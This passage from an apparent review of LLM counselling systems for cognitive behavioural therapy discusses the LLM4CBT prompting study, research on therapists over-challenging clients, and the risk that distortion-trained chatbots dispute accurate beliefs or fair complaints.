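The paper's own example gives some reason to doubt that a system can add cognitive work without losing warmth. A client can't refuse requests from two older colleagues. An ordinary counselling model suggests explaining the difficulty to them, while the system with the controller asks what the client thinks refusing means. The client answers that it might mean being disliked or not being competent enough, which is the kind of belief a CBT therapist would want to find. But all four of the system's replies are only questions. When the client admits to feeling anxious, guilty and not good enough, the system asks its next question without expressing any sympathy.

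### Adding questions with instructions

LLM4CBT needs no training. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 written instructions to act as a professional therapist, to reflect and normalise the patient's experience instead of offering solutions, and to use the "downward arrow". In this technique, the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true until a deeper belief emerges.

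The researchers took 7,669 therapist remarks from real sessions and had GPT-4 respond to the same patients' messages. Another language model sorted all the replies into categories such as questions, reflections and solutions. GPT-4's reply fell into the same category as the human therapist's 43.4% of the time with the CBT instructions and 16.2% of the time without them.

This large improvement comes mostly from the model asking more questions. By the researchers' count, about 51% of the human therapists' remarks were questions, so a program that asked a question every time would have scored higher than LLM4CBT. The test also put the model at a disadvantage by showing it only the patient's latest message, and a different move from the therapist's is not necessarily a worse one.

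More interestingly, LLM4CBT did not press a simulated patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who was not ready to talk. It replied "Whenever you are ready", whereas GPT-4 without the instructions said that it was an AI and asked another question. Kim and colleagues give only a few such examples, all with simulated patients, and did not measure warmth or outcomes.

Instructions and controllers are cheaper than training and work with newer, stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 in the STREAMS system. But instructions can upset the balance between warmth and challenge, as the accuracy prompt did in the *FIGS* tests. Kim and colleagues also warn that instructions don't strongly guarantee safe behaviour.

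### Challenging too much

A model that does more cognitive work can do it too early or direct it at a true belief. Human therapists make these mistakes too. Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, studied 30 depressed clients and counted how often therapists pointed out links such as "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed". Clients whose therapists did this more had worse symptoms at the end of treatment on one of three measures, with a correlation of 0.44 after adjusting for initial severity and medication use. The other two measures showed no significant link. A stronger alliance between client and therapist was associated with more improvement on all three.

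The study was small, and the researchers coded only half an hour of one session per client. They counted explanations of how thoughts affect feelings rather than Socratic questions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that patients improved more after sessions with more questioning. Therapists may also have pushed harder with clients who were already doing badly.

Castonguay and colleagues found that therapists sometimes pressed the CBT rationale harder when the relationship was in trouble. In a later account of the same study, Castonguay (2004) explains that some therapists, following their treatment manual, treated clients' complaints about the therapy as distorted thoughts to challenge. This seemed to make the relationship worse.

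A chatbot could easily do the same. Suppose the employee with the harsh manager writes, "You keep asking me for evidence. You never listen." A model trained to look for distortions might notice "never", label the complaint overgeneralization and ask for evidence that it doesn't listen. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* instead recommends that therapists set the treatment plan aside for a while, explore and validate the client's experience, and accept at least part of the responsibility. Researchers know little about how much such moments affect recovery. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) found only four publications that met the criteria for its meta-analysis.

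The Zhong training makes over-challenging more likely because the program that picks strategies sees only the current message and its labels, so it can't learn to wait until the counsellor has listened for a few turns. The final model does see the earlier conversation, which may help it time challenges better. Zhong and colleagues also took some care over excessive confrontation. Before training, they used 432 human-scored cases to calibrate the language model that judges improvement. Annotators had marked responses in these cases that were too aggressive or showed too little empathy.

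The training data are a bigger problem, because Zhong and colleagues removed conversations without distortions. A model that rarely sees accurate thinking has little chance to learn not to challenge it. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text* (2019) reports that an early detector did poorly on undistorted text, likely in part because only 10.8% of its passages contained no distortion.

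Some of the labels may also teach the model to dispute reasonable beliefs. In the annotation manual, a person says they should be able to score higher if they weren't so worried. The manual labels this a "should statement" that sets an unrealistic standard. But the person may just be predicting that they would do better in exams if they were calmer, which is quite likely true. A counsellor who challenged that belief would miss the more useful question of how to manage the worry.

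Kolonin and Arinicheva warn that false alarms from a distortion detector could lead to inappropriate treatment if a therapist relied on it blindly. The risk is probably greater when a chatbot acts on the detector's output without a therapist to check it. One simple precaution is to report a distortion only when it is unambiguous, as *Signs of Struggle* instructed a model to do. This would reduce false alarms but miss more of the subtler distortions.

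Even if the trained model labelled thoughts cautiously, it would still lack a good response when a fear turns out to be justified, because none of the ten strategies in the Zhong training is problem-solving. Researchers could teach the model this skill by adding it as an eleventh strategy and including accurate beliefs and fair complaints in the training conversations. Raters would also need a score that falls when a counsellor keeps disputing something true.
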